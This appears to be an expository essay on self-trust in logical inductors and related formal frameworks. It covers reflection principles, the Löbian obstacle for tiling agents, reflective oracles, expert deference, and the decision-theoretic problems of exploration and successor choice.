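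The error also matters more for conditions that she thinks unlikely. The theorems are about products such as T × w′, and getting a conditional probability from them requires dividing by the expected weight. If the expected weight is 0.001 and the estimate of the product may still be off by 0.001, the error after division could be as large as 1, and the guarantee would not constrain the conditional probability at all. The informal reading of self-trust is therefore reliable only when the expected weight is much larger than the remaining error. If she thinks it less and less likely over time that her confidence in sentences of some kind will ever exceed 95 percent, the theorem may never limit what she would believe on learning that it will.

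### Whether this is only the martingale property

These results have counterparts in ordinary probability theory. A martingale is a sequence of uncertain quantities in which the expected next value always equals the present one, like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. The probabilities of a Bayesian who learns from evidence form a martingale according to her own current probabilities. The weighted theorem also has a counterpart, because probability theory defines a later estimate of X as the quantity that has the same weighted average as X for every weight that the later evidence determines.

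The objection is right about the form of the results, but the ordinary proof applies only to coherent probabilities revised by Bayes' theorem. A logical inductor's daily prices need not be coherent, and it doesn't use Bayes' theorem to revise them.

A coherent reasoner also couldn't have the beliefs in the example with three possible futures. A program computes the price of A on day f(n), so the theory proves what that price is, and someone with coherent probabilities would already be certain of it. Only a reasoner who isn't logically omniscient can be unsure whether the price will be 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long-run version of the martingale property for such a reasoner from the fact that efficient traders can't exploit her. Ordinary probability theory derives the property from logical omniscience.

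The objection does identify a limit of self-trust. A reasoner who never changed her mind, and knew it, would satisfy all four results trivially, because her present probability would always equal the later one she expected. Self-trust therefore doesn't show that a reasoner's later beliefs will be any good. For a logical inductor, other results show this, such as the result that it learns theorems promptly.

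In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe self-trust as a requirement about accuracy. They ask that a good reasoner thinking about a hard problem expect her future beliefs about it to be more accurate than her present ones. We can check this by measuring her error as the squared difference between her probability for a sentence and its truth value. If she is at probability q, and takes q at face value, she expects an error of

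q × (1 − q)² + (1 − q) × q² = q × (1 − q).

In the example, her probability today is 0.46, so she expects an error of 0.46 × 0.54, or about 0.248. Her expected error on the later day is

0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8) + 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.17.

She therefore expects to be more accurate later. The calculation assumes that she trusts her later probabilities, and the weighted theorem justifies this assumption in the long run. Her later price is a number between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with the prices, so it can serve as the weight w′. The theorem then implies that her estimate of T × P′(A) approaches her estimate of P′(A)², which is all the calculation requires.

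In general, the improvement in accuracy she expects equals the expected squared change in her probability, which is about 0.078 here. The reasoner who never changes her mind therefore expects no improvement, and a logical inductor's expected improvement on L(n) is almost zero because its present and later probabilities are both near 0.5.

### Whether she trusts the beliefs she would reach in the end

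The later day f(n) can be enormous, but it is always a specific day that a program can compute. The limits of her prices aren't her prices on any specific day, so no deferral function can correspond to them, and the four theorems don't imply that she trusts them.

Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some logical inductor over Peano arithmetic does. Write P∞(A) for the limit of the price of A. The inductor would have to meet two conditions for every sentence A:

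- Peano arithmetic proves that P∞(A) exists and lies between 0 and 1.
- Eₙ(P∞(A)) − Pₙ(A) tends to 0 as n grows.

Peano arithmetic can't use the usual proof that a logical inductor's prices have limits, because that proof assumes that the theory the inductor learns from is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Garrabrant describes a simple fix, which is to add an instruction to the algorithm that sets all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever reaches a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the algorithm never carries out this instruction, so the prices are the same as before. But Peano arithmetic can now prove that the limits exist, because the usual proof applies if it is consistent, and every limit is 0 if it isn't.

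This inductor meets the first condition but fails the second. The price of a trivially true sentence such as "1+1=2" tends to 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the limit of this price is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, so the reasoner's estimate of the limit tends to her limiting probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent. That probability is below 1, because Peano arithmetic's consistency is independent of its axioms. If it is 0.9, she becomes practically certain that 1+1=2 but expects her final probability for it to be only about 0.9.

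No such gap appears for any computable later day. For every deferral function f, she learns to expect that no contradiction will turn up by day f(n), so she expects the price of "1+1=2" to still be near 1 then. Her doubt is only about the open worlds in which a non-standard number encodes a contradiction. In those worlds, the prices drop to 0 later than any day she can name, but still before the limit.

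Garrabrant suggested using a different deductive process, which adds a sentence only if it doesn't conflict with those already accepted. Peano arithmetic could then prove that the algorithm is a logical inductor over some consistent theory, even without proving that the theory is Peano arithmetic. A commenter on the post tried a construction of this kind, but later marked one step of the argument as false and thought the construction was probably broken.

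The false step was the claim that, for any sentence and any margin, Peano arithmetic can prove for all but finitely many days that the day's price is within the margin of its limit. If it could, and its proofs were true, a program could search for these proofs and compute every limit to any precision. Since only theorems have a limit of 1, the program could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. Peano arithmetic can prove that a price settles without being able to prove, for any particular day, that the price is already close to its limit.

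The same commenter also argued that the reasoner's expectation of her own price on a computable day f(n) would, in the long run, stay the same whether she supposed that Peano arithmetic is consistent or inconsistent. If this is right, questions about the consistency of arithmetic affect her trust in her limiting beliefs but not her trust in her beliefs on any day she can compute.

Garrabrant left open whether any logical inductor meets both conditions, and noted that the question might be easy. Even a positive answer would cover only the rule about averages. He also asked whether the self-trust condition itself has a version for limiting beliefs.

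## Other ways to weaken self-trust

A logical inductor handles liar sentences by using soft thresholds and tolerating errors that shrink over time. Another reasoner could instead trust only theories weaker than her own, know her probabilities only to within open intervals, get a random answer when a probability is exactly at a cut-off, or treat her later self as an expert who may be wrong about herself.

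### Trusting only weaker theories

In "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that takes an action b only if its theory T proves "if I do b, then G", where G is its goal. Such an action could be building a successor or, equivalently, rewriting its own program. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves successors built like itself, so that the design can repeat like tiles on a floor.

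Suppose the successor would use the same rule and the same theory. Before building it, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will lead to G. It knows that the successor will do b only if T proves "if b, then G". So for every action b open to the successor, the agent needs

□(b → G) → (b → G).

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves b → G. Unless the agent works out in advance what the successor will choose, it can approve the successor only if it can prove that every action open to the successor leads to G, in which case the choice wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

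The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ together with every statement "if T₀ proves A, then A", and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because the axioms of T₃ include every statement "if T₂ proves A, then A". That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no theory in the chain has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

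The drawback is that the chain ends. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ allows for a hundred replacements, each able to prove less than the one before, and the last can't approve any successor of this kind. Combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest into one theory doesn't help much, because the first successor still has to use some particular theory in the list. If it uses T₅₀₀, only five hundred replacements remain.

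A weaker test of trust requires only that a theory be consistent with the statement that its theorems are true. *Minimising disquotational truth* (Brocci and Leigh, 2026) discusses this test for theories of truth. Peano arithmetic passes if its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. But the test doesn't help Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, which can't act on a statement just because it is consistent with the agent's theory.

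Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe ways to keep the chain from running out. One is an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next reliable. Another, due to Benya Fallenstein, lets an agent approve an exact copy of itself. It adds a symbol κ to the theory, standing for an unspecified whole number, and changes the goal to "nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps". Whenever the theory proves a statement about κ, it may conclude the same statement about κ − 1, as long as κ is above 0.

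Suppose the agent hands over to its copy after one step. The copy will act only if it proves that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. From the fact that such a proof exists, the agent can conclude only that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps. But it has also checked its own step, which makes κ steps in all, so it can approve the copy. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the theory can infer from a proof about one number only the same claim about a smaller number. The new axioms are true for every κ. When κ is 0 they require nothing, so they are true, and so is every theorem. When κ is 1 they require only that the theorems be true at 0, so they are true again. The same argument then covers 2, 3 and so on.

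A 2017 post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, reaches a similar result with simpler tools. A program X accepts a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. Every program meets this condition when compared with itself, so X accepts an exact copy. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves only truths, which X never has to prove. If X can't lose in one step, then neither can Y. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so Y can't either, and so on for any number of steps.

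Both methods suit goals that involve avoiding something. An agent that always has κ safe steps ahead of it, or that never gets closer to losing, could still put off a useful task forever.

### Reflection with open intervals

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". One response is to leave such sentences neither true nor false. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that this also leaves many harmless and interesting properties undefined, and that the language can't test which ones. Brocci and Leigh develop another response, which keeps the rule that "A is true" is equivalent to A, but only for sentences in which "true" appears under an even number of negations. In "this sentence is not true",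 it appears under one negation, so the rule doesn't apply.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. They add a symbol P to the language for the reasoner's own probability function, and ask that for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

A reasoner who gives A a probability of 0.637 is then certain that her probability for A is between 0.63 and 0.64, and also that it is between 0.6369 and 0.6371. The range can be as narrow as she likes, but she need not be certain that her probability is exactly 0.637.

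Let L be a sentence that is true exactly when P(L) is below 0.5. As with a logical inductor's price for a liar sentence about the present, any value of P(L) other than 0.5 leads to a contradiction, because the reasoner would know which side of 0.5 it was on. If she knew that P(L) was exactly 0.5, she would be certain that L was false, which is again a contradiction. But she knows only open intervals that contain P(L), and every open interval around 0.5 includes numbers on both sides, so she can't tell whether P(L) is below 0.5. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, a commentary on the paper by Christiano and his co-authors, gives this argument for any cut-off above 0 and up to 1.

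The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Brouwer's theorem, which LIA relies on, concerns a rule that sends each point to a single point. In Kakutani's theorem, the rule sends each point to a set of points, and the theorem guarantees that some point belongs to the set it is sent to. Here the points are the coherent probability functions that are certain of the theory's axioms. The rule sends each function P to the set of those functions that are certain of every true open-interval statement about P. A function that belongs to the set it is sent to is certain of every such statement about itself, as the condition requires.

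Kakutani's theorem needs three things:

- No set may be empty. To find a member of the set for P, take any world in which the theory holds, let the symbol P stand for the numbers that the function P actually gives, and put all the probability on that world.
- Each set must contain every mixture of its members. If two functions are both certain of a statement, so is any mixture of them.
- The rule must respect limits. Suppose some functions approach P, and members of their sets approach Q. Then Q must be in the set for P.

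The third requirement explains why the intervals are open. If P(A) is strictly between a and b, then functions close enough to P also give A a probability between a and b. The members of the sets assigned to those functions are certain of this, and so is their limit Q. If the intervals included their endpoints, P(A) could be exactly a while every function approaching P gave A a probability slightly below a, and Q might not be certain that P(A) is in the interval. Open intervals serve the same purpose here as the continuity of traders' orders in a logical inductor's market.

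For L alone, we can graph the rule on a square. The rule sends any probability below 0.5 to 1, because a function that assigns probability 1 to the interval statements also assigns probability 1 to L. It sends any probability above 0.5 to 0. At exactly 0.5, the interval statements don't determine the probability of L, so the rule allows every value from 0 to 1. The graph is two horizontal lines joined by a vertical line at 0.5, and it crosses the diagonal only at 0.5.

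The resulting probabilities are logically omniscient, so no program can compute them, even to within 10 percent. Kakutani's theorem also gives no procedure for finding the fixed point.

According to *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, this P also can't give probability 1 to the general statement that it meets the open-interval condition, because a contradiction would follow. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a stronger result. If P is coherent and meets the condition, it gives probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and meets a version of the condition stated inside the language, so the reasoner is certain that she lacks at least one of the two properties she has.

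*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that any coherent P that meets the condition puts all its probability on non-standard worlds, which contain numbers larger than every ordinary one. When P(L) is 0.5, for example, half of the reasoner's probability is on worlds in which the symbol P(L) stands for something below 0.5, but by less than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. A logical inductor's doubts also involve non-standard worlds, but it doesn't have to rule out the ordinary ones.

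Another option is to give up exact probabilities for some sentences. *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth to give such sentences a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. This avoids choosing a number for L, but a range that wide doesn't help a reasoner who has to bet on the sentence.

### Answering at random at the threshold

In computing theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer for itself. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. The programs that consult them can toss coins, and can ask about any program that uses the same oracle, including themselves. For a program M that always outputs 0 or 1, a question has the form "is the probability that M outputs 1 above p?", where p is a fraction. If q is the actual probability, the oracle

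- answers yes if q > p,
- answers no if q < p,
- answers yes or no at random, in whatever proportion it likes, if q = p.

A contrary program might ask the oracle whether it is itself more than 50 percent likely to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always said yes, the program would never output 1, and if the oracle always said no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and at that value the oracle may answer at random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must treat this program in this way. If the program asked about 80 percent instead, the oracle would say yes 20 percent of the time, and the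 program would output 1 with probability 0.8.

The slightly unreliable brain scanner also had a probability that was exactly right, but its reports were random across a whole range of probabilities, while the oracle's answers are random only at the cut-off. A program can still find its own probability to any precision by questioning the oracle and repeatedly halving an interval. If a question hits the exact value, the answer is random, but both halves have that value as an endpoint, so the search converges to it either way.

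The original proof that reflective oracles exist used a fixed-point argument and gave no way to construct one. Jan Leike and others later found one that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses for each answer's probability that converge to the right value, but it can't determine how close any guess is. Wyeth and colleagues extend this to programs with more than two possible outputs. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, or even to within 10 percent. If one could, a program could compute the oracle's answer about its own behavior without querying the oracle and then do the opposite, with no random answer to prevent the contradiction.

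*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why ordinary oracles don't solve the problem. A Solomonoff-style predictor does at least as well as every hypothesis in some class, apart from a limited total error. With an ordinary oracle, this predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it uses. A stronger oracle can compute it but also allows more hypotheses, and that oracle can't compute the best predictor for the larger class. This resembles the chain of theories, in which trusting one theory always requires a stronger one. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to its own class, so programs that use the oracle can also use the predictor's forecasts to build new hypotheses.

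Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies its forecasts for the odd bits and is certain of the repetition on the even ones. The predictor's shortfall on each bit is the natural logarithm of the hypothesis's probability for the bit that occurs divided by the predictor's. The total shortfall is limited, and if describing the hypothesis takes 100 bits, including a fixed overhead, the limit is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. Each time the predictor gives a repetition a probability of 90 percent or less, it adds at least ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, to the total, so it can do this at most 657 times. The same kind of comparison shows that the predictor is well calibrated.

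This is close to how traders keep a logical inductor accurate, except that here the next bit always arrives immediately, while a trader may have to wait billions of days for a proof.

Reflective oracles also give players in a game consistent beliefs about each other. In matching pennies, one player wins if their two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. If each player predicts the other by running the other's program, the two programs keep running each other and never finish. With a shared reflective oracle, each player can instead ask the oracle how likely the other is to show heads. The only stable answer is 50 percent, and the players end up choosing at random without being programmed to.

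Wyeth and colleagues use the same method to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. They can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Reflective oracles let these agents predict themselves and one another consistently while they consider every computable universe.

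These agents need an oracle that nobody can build. An approximation eventually gets every answer nearly right, but until then it has no guarantee comparable to a logical inductor's guarantee against efficient traders. The oracle also changes the problem by making the contrary program's output random, so that 0.5 is exactly the right probability for it, whereas a logical inductor's liar sentence is either true or false.

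### Treating one's later self as an expert

Philosophers study van Fraassen's principle as one case of a wider question, how to defer to an expert. *Deference Done Right* lists several possible experts, including highly rational people, objective chances, and one's own future and present probabilities. Let Q be the expert's probability function, which you may not know, and let q be one particular function that it might be. A rule of van Fraassen's kind is

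P(A given Q = q) = q(A).

This fails if the expert isn't certain what her own probabilities are. Let A be the statement "Q = q". Your probability for A given that Q = q is 1, so the rule requires q(A) to be 1. But if she is only 60 percent sure that her probabilities are those in q, then q(A) is 0.6. Philosophers call such experts modest. A logical inductor is modest in much the same sense, since its estimates of its own prices are only approximate.

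Adam Elga proposed a revised rule in 2013:

P(A given Q = q) = q(A given Q = q).

Under the revised rule, you defer to the opinion the expert would have if she learned her own probabilities. If A is "Q = q", both sides equal 1. The rule also handles the liar sentence about a later day without a soft threshold. If you learn that your later probability for L will be 0.3, you become certain of L, and so would your later self on learning the same thing.

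But Elga's revised rule is too weak. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides it. A supposed expert is 90 percent confident of tails whenever it lands heads, and 90 percent confident of heads whenever it lands tails. Anyone who learns her exact probabilities, including her, can tell how the coin landed. You therefore satisfy the rule, even though she is always confident of the wrong answer. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and two co-authors, 2021) calls such a person an anti-expert and looks for a rule that excludes her.

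Their starting point is a condition called Trust, which Kevin Dorst had proposed the year before. In its simplest form, it requires for every sentence A and every number t that

P(A given Q(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If you learn that the expert is at least 90 percent confident of A, you should be at least 90 percent confident too. The full rule also applies when you and the expert both suppose that another statement is true. The anti-expert fails, because the coin has certainly landed tails when she is 90 percent confident of heads. Now suppose another expert is 90 percent confident of heads when the coin lands heads, and 90 percent confident of tails when it lands tails. She passes, because learning that she is at least 90 percent confident of heads makes you certain of heads. A rule like van Fraassen's would instead require you to be exactly 90 percent confident.

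Total Trust extends the condition from sentences to any uncertain quantity X. Write E for your estimate and Q(X) for the expert's. The condition is

E(X given Q(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Dorst and colleagues connect this with decisions. Suppose you can pay t dollars for something worth X dollars, and you let the expert buy it on your behalf whenever her estimate is at least t. Let w be 1 if she buys and 0 if she doesn't. You expect to gain

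E((X − t) × w) = E(X × w) − t × E(w),

and Total Trust requires exactly that this never be negative. Applied to −X, it also implies that you never expect to do better by always buying. Dorst and colleagues prove this for decisions in general. You meet Total Trust exactly when, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's opinions than your own. They also show that this is equivalent to always expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours.

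In the earlier example with three possible futures, the reasoner thinks her later probability for A will be 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Today her probability is 0.46, so she would not buy a share of A for 50 cents. If she leaves the choice to her later self, she will buy in the last two cases, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.11 dollars.

Total Trust's requirement that E(X × w) be at least t × E(w) has the same form as the logical inductor's self-trust condition. The inductor's condition differs in using a soft threshold instead of a sharp one and in allowing an error that shrinks to zero. The weighted theorem for logical inductors covers uncertain quantities as well as sentences, so in the long run a logical inductor satisfies a soft version of Total Trust towards its later self.

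The soft threshold wouldn't be enough without the allowance for error. A soft threshold is an average of sharp ones spread over its band, so anyone who meets Total Trust also meets the soft version. Conversely, a coherent reasoner who met the soft version exactly, for bands of every width, would meet Total Trust. But no coherent reasoner can meet Total Trust towards her later self for L. The sharp condition fails at 0.5, as before, unless she is certain that her later probability will be below 0.5. In that case, she is certain of L while expecting her later self to give it a probability below 0.5. A logical inductor avoids this problem because its soft weight at 0.5 becomes negligible in the long run.

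It is reasonable for Total Trust to fail here, because if she let her later self decide whether to buy L at 50 cents, her later self would buy exactly when L was false. Total Trust works well as a test of which experts deserve deference, but it isn't a method for building a reasoner who passes. It also assumes coherent probabilities, which a bounded reasoner doesn't have.

### One sentence under each rule

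The sentence "my probability for this is below 0.5" has to change slightly for an agent that only uses proofs. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever its theory proves and 0 to everything else. For a successor that uses T₁, the sentence then means "T₁ does not prove this sentence". If T₁ proved the sentence, it would be false, but T₂ has an axiom that if T₁ proves the sentence, then it is true. T₂ can therefore prove that T₁ doesn't prove the sentence, which is the same as proving the sentence itself. The agent that uses T₂ knows something its successor can't prove, but this causes no conflict because the agent relies only on what the successor does prove.

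| Rule | What happens to the sentence | Can a program carry it out? | When the rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker theories | The agent proves it, but the successor can't | Yes, by searching for proofs | From the start, until the chain runs out |
| Open intervals | Its probability is exactly 0.5 | No | Always, since the probabilities never change |
| Reflective oracle | As a program's output, it comes out true half the time | Only in the limit | At once with the oracle, with no known date for approximations |
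| Elga's revised rule | Learning the later probability settles it | The rule gives no algorithm | At once |
| Total Trust | The later self fails as an expert on it | The rule gives no algorithm | At once, but not for this sentence |
| Logical inductor | Its price tends to 0.5 | Yes, very slowly | In the long run, with no known date |

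## Relying on future beliefs when choosing actions and successors

The self-trust condition concerns a reasoner's beliefs. If she leaves a decision to her later self or to a successor she builds, she also needs good estimates of what each choice would lead to, including choices she rarely or never makes.

### When waiting is worth more than acting now

Suppose the reasoner has to decide whether to publish a proof. Publishing a correct proof is worth 10 points to her, publishing a wrong one costs her 20, and withholding it is worth nothing. If her probability that the proof is correct is p, publishing is worth

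10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20,

so she should publish only if p is above two thirds. Today p is 0.6 and publishing is worth −2, so if she has to decide now, she withholds the proof and gets 0.

She can instead spend another day checking, which loses her 1 point. She thinks she is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.3. At 0.9 she will publish, which is worth 7, and at 0.3 she will withhold. So waiting is worth 0.5 × 7 − 1 = 2.5 points.

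The figure of 7 depends on self-trust. If she expected to overreact, and thought the proof only 70 percent likely to be correct when her later self is 90 percent confident in it, publishing at that point would be worth 1. Waiting would then be worth 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5, so she should decide today. The weighted self-trust theorem rules out a lasting discrepancy of this kind when the rule for publishing uses a soft threshold.

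But she is comparing what happens if she waits with what happens if she doesn't, so her trust has to survive conditioning on the action she takes. For any quantity X that matters to the decision, she needs

E(X given that I wait) = E(my later estimate of X given that I wait).

The theorem doesn't guarantee this. Suppose she waits on only one occasion in a hundred, and when she does, her later self is 90 percent confident of proofs that are correct only 40 percent of the time. Averaged over all occasions, this error is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If she waits more and more rarely, the average tends to 0, as the theorem requires, even though her later estimates when she waits are still off by 50 percentage points.

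### What she believes about actions she never takes

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how bad such estimates can be. Every day an agent chooses between $5 and $10, which give it a utility of 0.5 and 1. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its utility given each action. It takes the $5 if the estimate for the $5 is higher, and the $10 otherwise. For some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the $5 every day.

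The cause is a trader that starts with most of the market's wealth. It uses bets that are cancelled if their condition is false, like those behind the inductor's conditional probabilities, to hold the estimate for the 5 at about 0.5 and the estimate for the 10 at about 0. The agent therefore takes the 5 and gets 0.5, as the trader predicted. The trader's absurd bets about the 10 are all cancelled, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

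The logical induction criterion allows this because no trader can profit by correcting the reasoner. Even a trader who correctly bets that the 10 is worth 1 has those bets cancelled.

A commenter asked whether making the market give every action at least some small probability would help. Sam Eisenstat replied that the agent would actually have to take the action sometimes, since the bad trader loses money only when its bets are settled. He also pointed out that this example goes away if the prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and give probability 1 to everything already proved. But he regarded the example as only an illustration, because the interesting decisions are those where the agent can't prove what each action leads to.

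### What exploration costs

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. Garrabrant adds a rule that if the inductor gives an action a probability below some small number ε, the agent takes it.

While the agent prefers the 5, "I take the 10 today" is true exactly when its own price is below ε. It is a liar sentence with a cut-off at ε, so its price settles near ε and it is true on about that fraction of days. On those days, the trader that undervalued the 10 loses money. It eventually runs out, and the agent learns to take the 10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

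With ε at 1 percent, the agent loses an average of only 0.005 a day to the remaining mistakes. The loss is much larger if one of the actions is disastrous. An agent that makes 100 decisions, with a 1 percent chance of taking the disastrous action each time, has a 37 percent chance of avoiding it every time.

The agent could explore less often over time, as long as the rate doesn't fall too quickly. If it explores with probability 1/n on day n, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million days and keeps exploring forever. If the probability is 1/n², the expected number of explorations over all time is less than 2, and the agent may never correct its mistakes. So an agent that explores often enough to learn will also eventually take any irreversible bad action available to it.

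Exploration can also teach the wrong lesson. Garrabrant changes the utility to

(amount taken + 100 × the inductor's probability that the agent takes the 5) / 1000.

This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put a large prize in a box if it expects you to leave a smaller prize behind. An agent that takes the 5 on 99 percent of days gets about 0.104 a day, while one that takes the 10 on 99 percent of days gets about 0.011. But on any given day, the inductor's probability is already fixed when the agent explores, and the inductor can't predict whether the agent is about to explore. With that probability fixed, taking the 10 always earns 0.005 more. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and loses almost all of the larger reward.

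For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent's occasional random defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's predictions, so they look profitable.

### Trusting a later self's beliefs but not its choices

The other obstacle in Garrabrant's post arises even if the later self's beliefs are perfectly accurate. A bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent learns it before acting. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know the bit, but it can work out what the agent would do in either case. The agent's utility is again the amount it takes divided by 1000. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets up to 0.1, depending on the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the 5 if the bit were 0.

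| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

Before it learns the bit, the agent should want the policy in the second row. But once it learns that the bit is 0, it can no longer get the larger reward, so taking the 10 is better. If the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. An agent that maximises its expected utility at the moment of acting therefore always takes the 10.

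The earlier agent accepts its later self's beliefs, since the later self knows the bit. It would still accept a loss to bind its later self to a different choice. Total Trust connects deferring to an expert's beliefs with letting the expert decide, but that connection assumes that an option's payoff doesn't depend on predictions of the expert's choice.

Updateless decision theory handles this case for an ordinary Bayesian agent by having it choose the policy that looks best according to the probabilities it had before learning anything. A logical inductor has no comparable starting probabilities, because its early prices can be nonsense.

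### Conditions for choosing a successor like oneself

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents needed a proof before they could approve a successor, but an agent with a logical inductor could rely on probabilities instead. Levine notes that an agent may need degrees of confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 post by Diffractor, looks for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility keeps choosing successors that do the same. At each step the agent chooses an action and a program to make the next choice. That program can be the agent's own or a different one. The post makes four assumptions:

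- The agent's estimate for "whatever I do" equals its estimate for the particular action it will take.
- The environment is fair, in the sense that an action isn't worth less because this agent is the one taking it.
- The agent can compute the next move of any program it considers as a successor, and copy it.
- The agent trusts its later estimates even when it conditions on its present action.

Each assumption rules out a real problem. Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor and always loses. If the agent judges each action by recomputing what it would have won by playing the other side, it learns to randomise and values heads and tails at 0.5 each. But it values "whatever I do" at 0, because it has lost every game. An agent that judges an action by supposing it takes that action would value all three at 0.

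The assumption about copying removes a different reason for the agent to give up control. In an environment that rewards a complicated dance, the agent might only half remember the steps while another program knows them exactly. The agent then has a good reason to hand control to that program, unless it can work out the program's next move, in which case it can make the move itself and keep its own way of choosing.

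The argument that the agent never gains by choosing another program, B, runs as follows:

1. Tomorrow's version of the agent will be able to compute B's next move and the program B would choose after that, so it could make both choices itself.
2. Tomorrow's version picks the option it estimates most highly. By its estimates, and given a fair environment, its choice is therefore at least as good as B's.
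3. The agent can prove this today, so given today's action, it expects tomorrow's estimate for itself to be at least as high as tomorrow's estimate for B.
4. Because the agent trusts tomorrow's estimates given today's action, its own estimates today must rank the two programs in the same way.

The agent doesn't need to know what its later self will do, only how its later self will choose.

### What conditional future-trust demands

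Step 4 uses the assumption that for a utility U and a statement A about today's action,

E today(E tomorrow(U) given A) = E today(U given A).

The post calls this conditional future-trust and says it is "emphatically false in general". For example, let U be 1 if a hidden coin landed heads and 0 if tails, and let A be the statement that it landed heads. Given A, U is certainly 1, so the right side is 1. But if she doesn't see the coin by tomorrow, her estimate tomorrow will be 0.5 whether or not A is true, so the left side is 0.5. If she will see the coin by tomorrow, both sides are 1.

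Diffractor therefore required tomorrow's probability for A to be 1 exactly when A is true, and thought it extremely plausible, though not certain, that logical inductors achieve this in the limit. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its theory can't prove. Diffractor replied that the claim covered only statements that a proof will settle by the next day, such as which action the agent took, and that the property may fail for others. In a later comment, Diffractor was less confident that the property holds for every condition.

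The weighted self-trust theorem supports the narrower claim for actions that the agent takes often enough. Take tomorrow's price for A as the weight. If the deductive process settles A by tomorrow, this price will be close to 1 when A is true and close to 0 when A is false, so weighting by it is nearly the same as counting only the cases where A holds. In the long run, the theorem then gives

E today(U × A) ≈ E today(E tomorrow(U) × A),

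where A counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Dividing both sides by today's probability for A gives conditional future-trust, as long as that probability doesn't shrink towards 0.

Exploration would keep that probability up, but it conflicts with the rest of the argument. Step 2 requires tomorrow's version of the agent to pick the best option by its own estimates, and an agent that explores sometimes picks a worse one on purpose. If the best option is worth 1 and the other 0.5, a successor that explores 1 percent of the time is worth 0.995 instead of 1. The agent would therefore prefer to switch off its successor's exploration, even though its own good estimates came from exploring, which Diffractor calls a "weird tension".

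The proof also uses exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies such equalities only approximately. If each handover could lose 0.001, a hundred handovers could lose 0.1 in total. Diffractor thought it promising that the proof involves looking only one step ahead, but considered the result unsatisfactory overall.

### Results for updateless agents

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without reference to any particular kind of belief. It treats an agent making one decision as separate from the same agent at other moments. One such agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to make any of a specified set of modifications to the other, it doesn't prefer to make one. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later moments when the available modifications could remove those properties.

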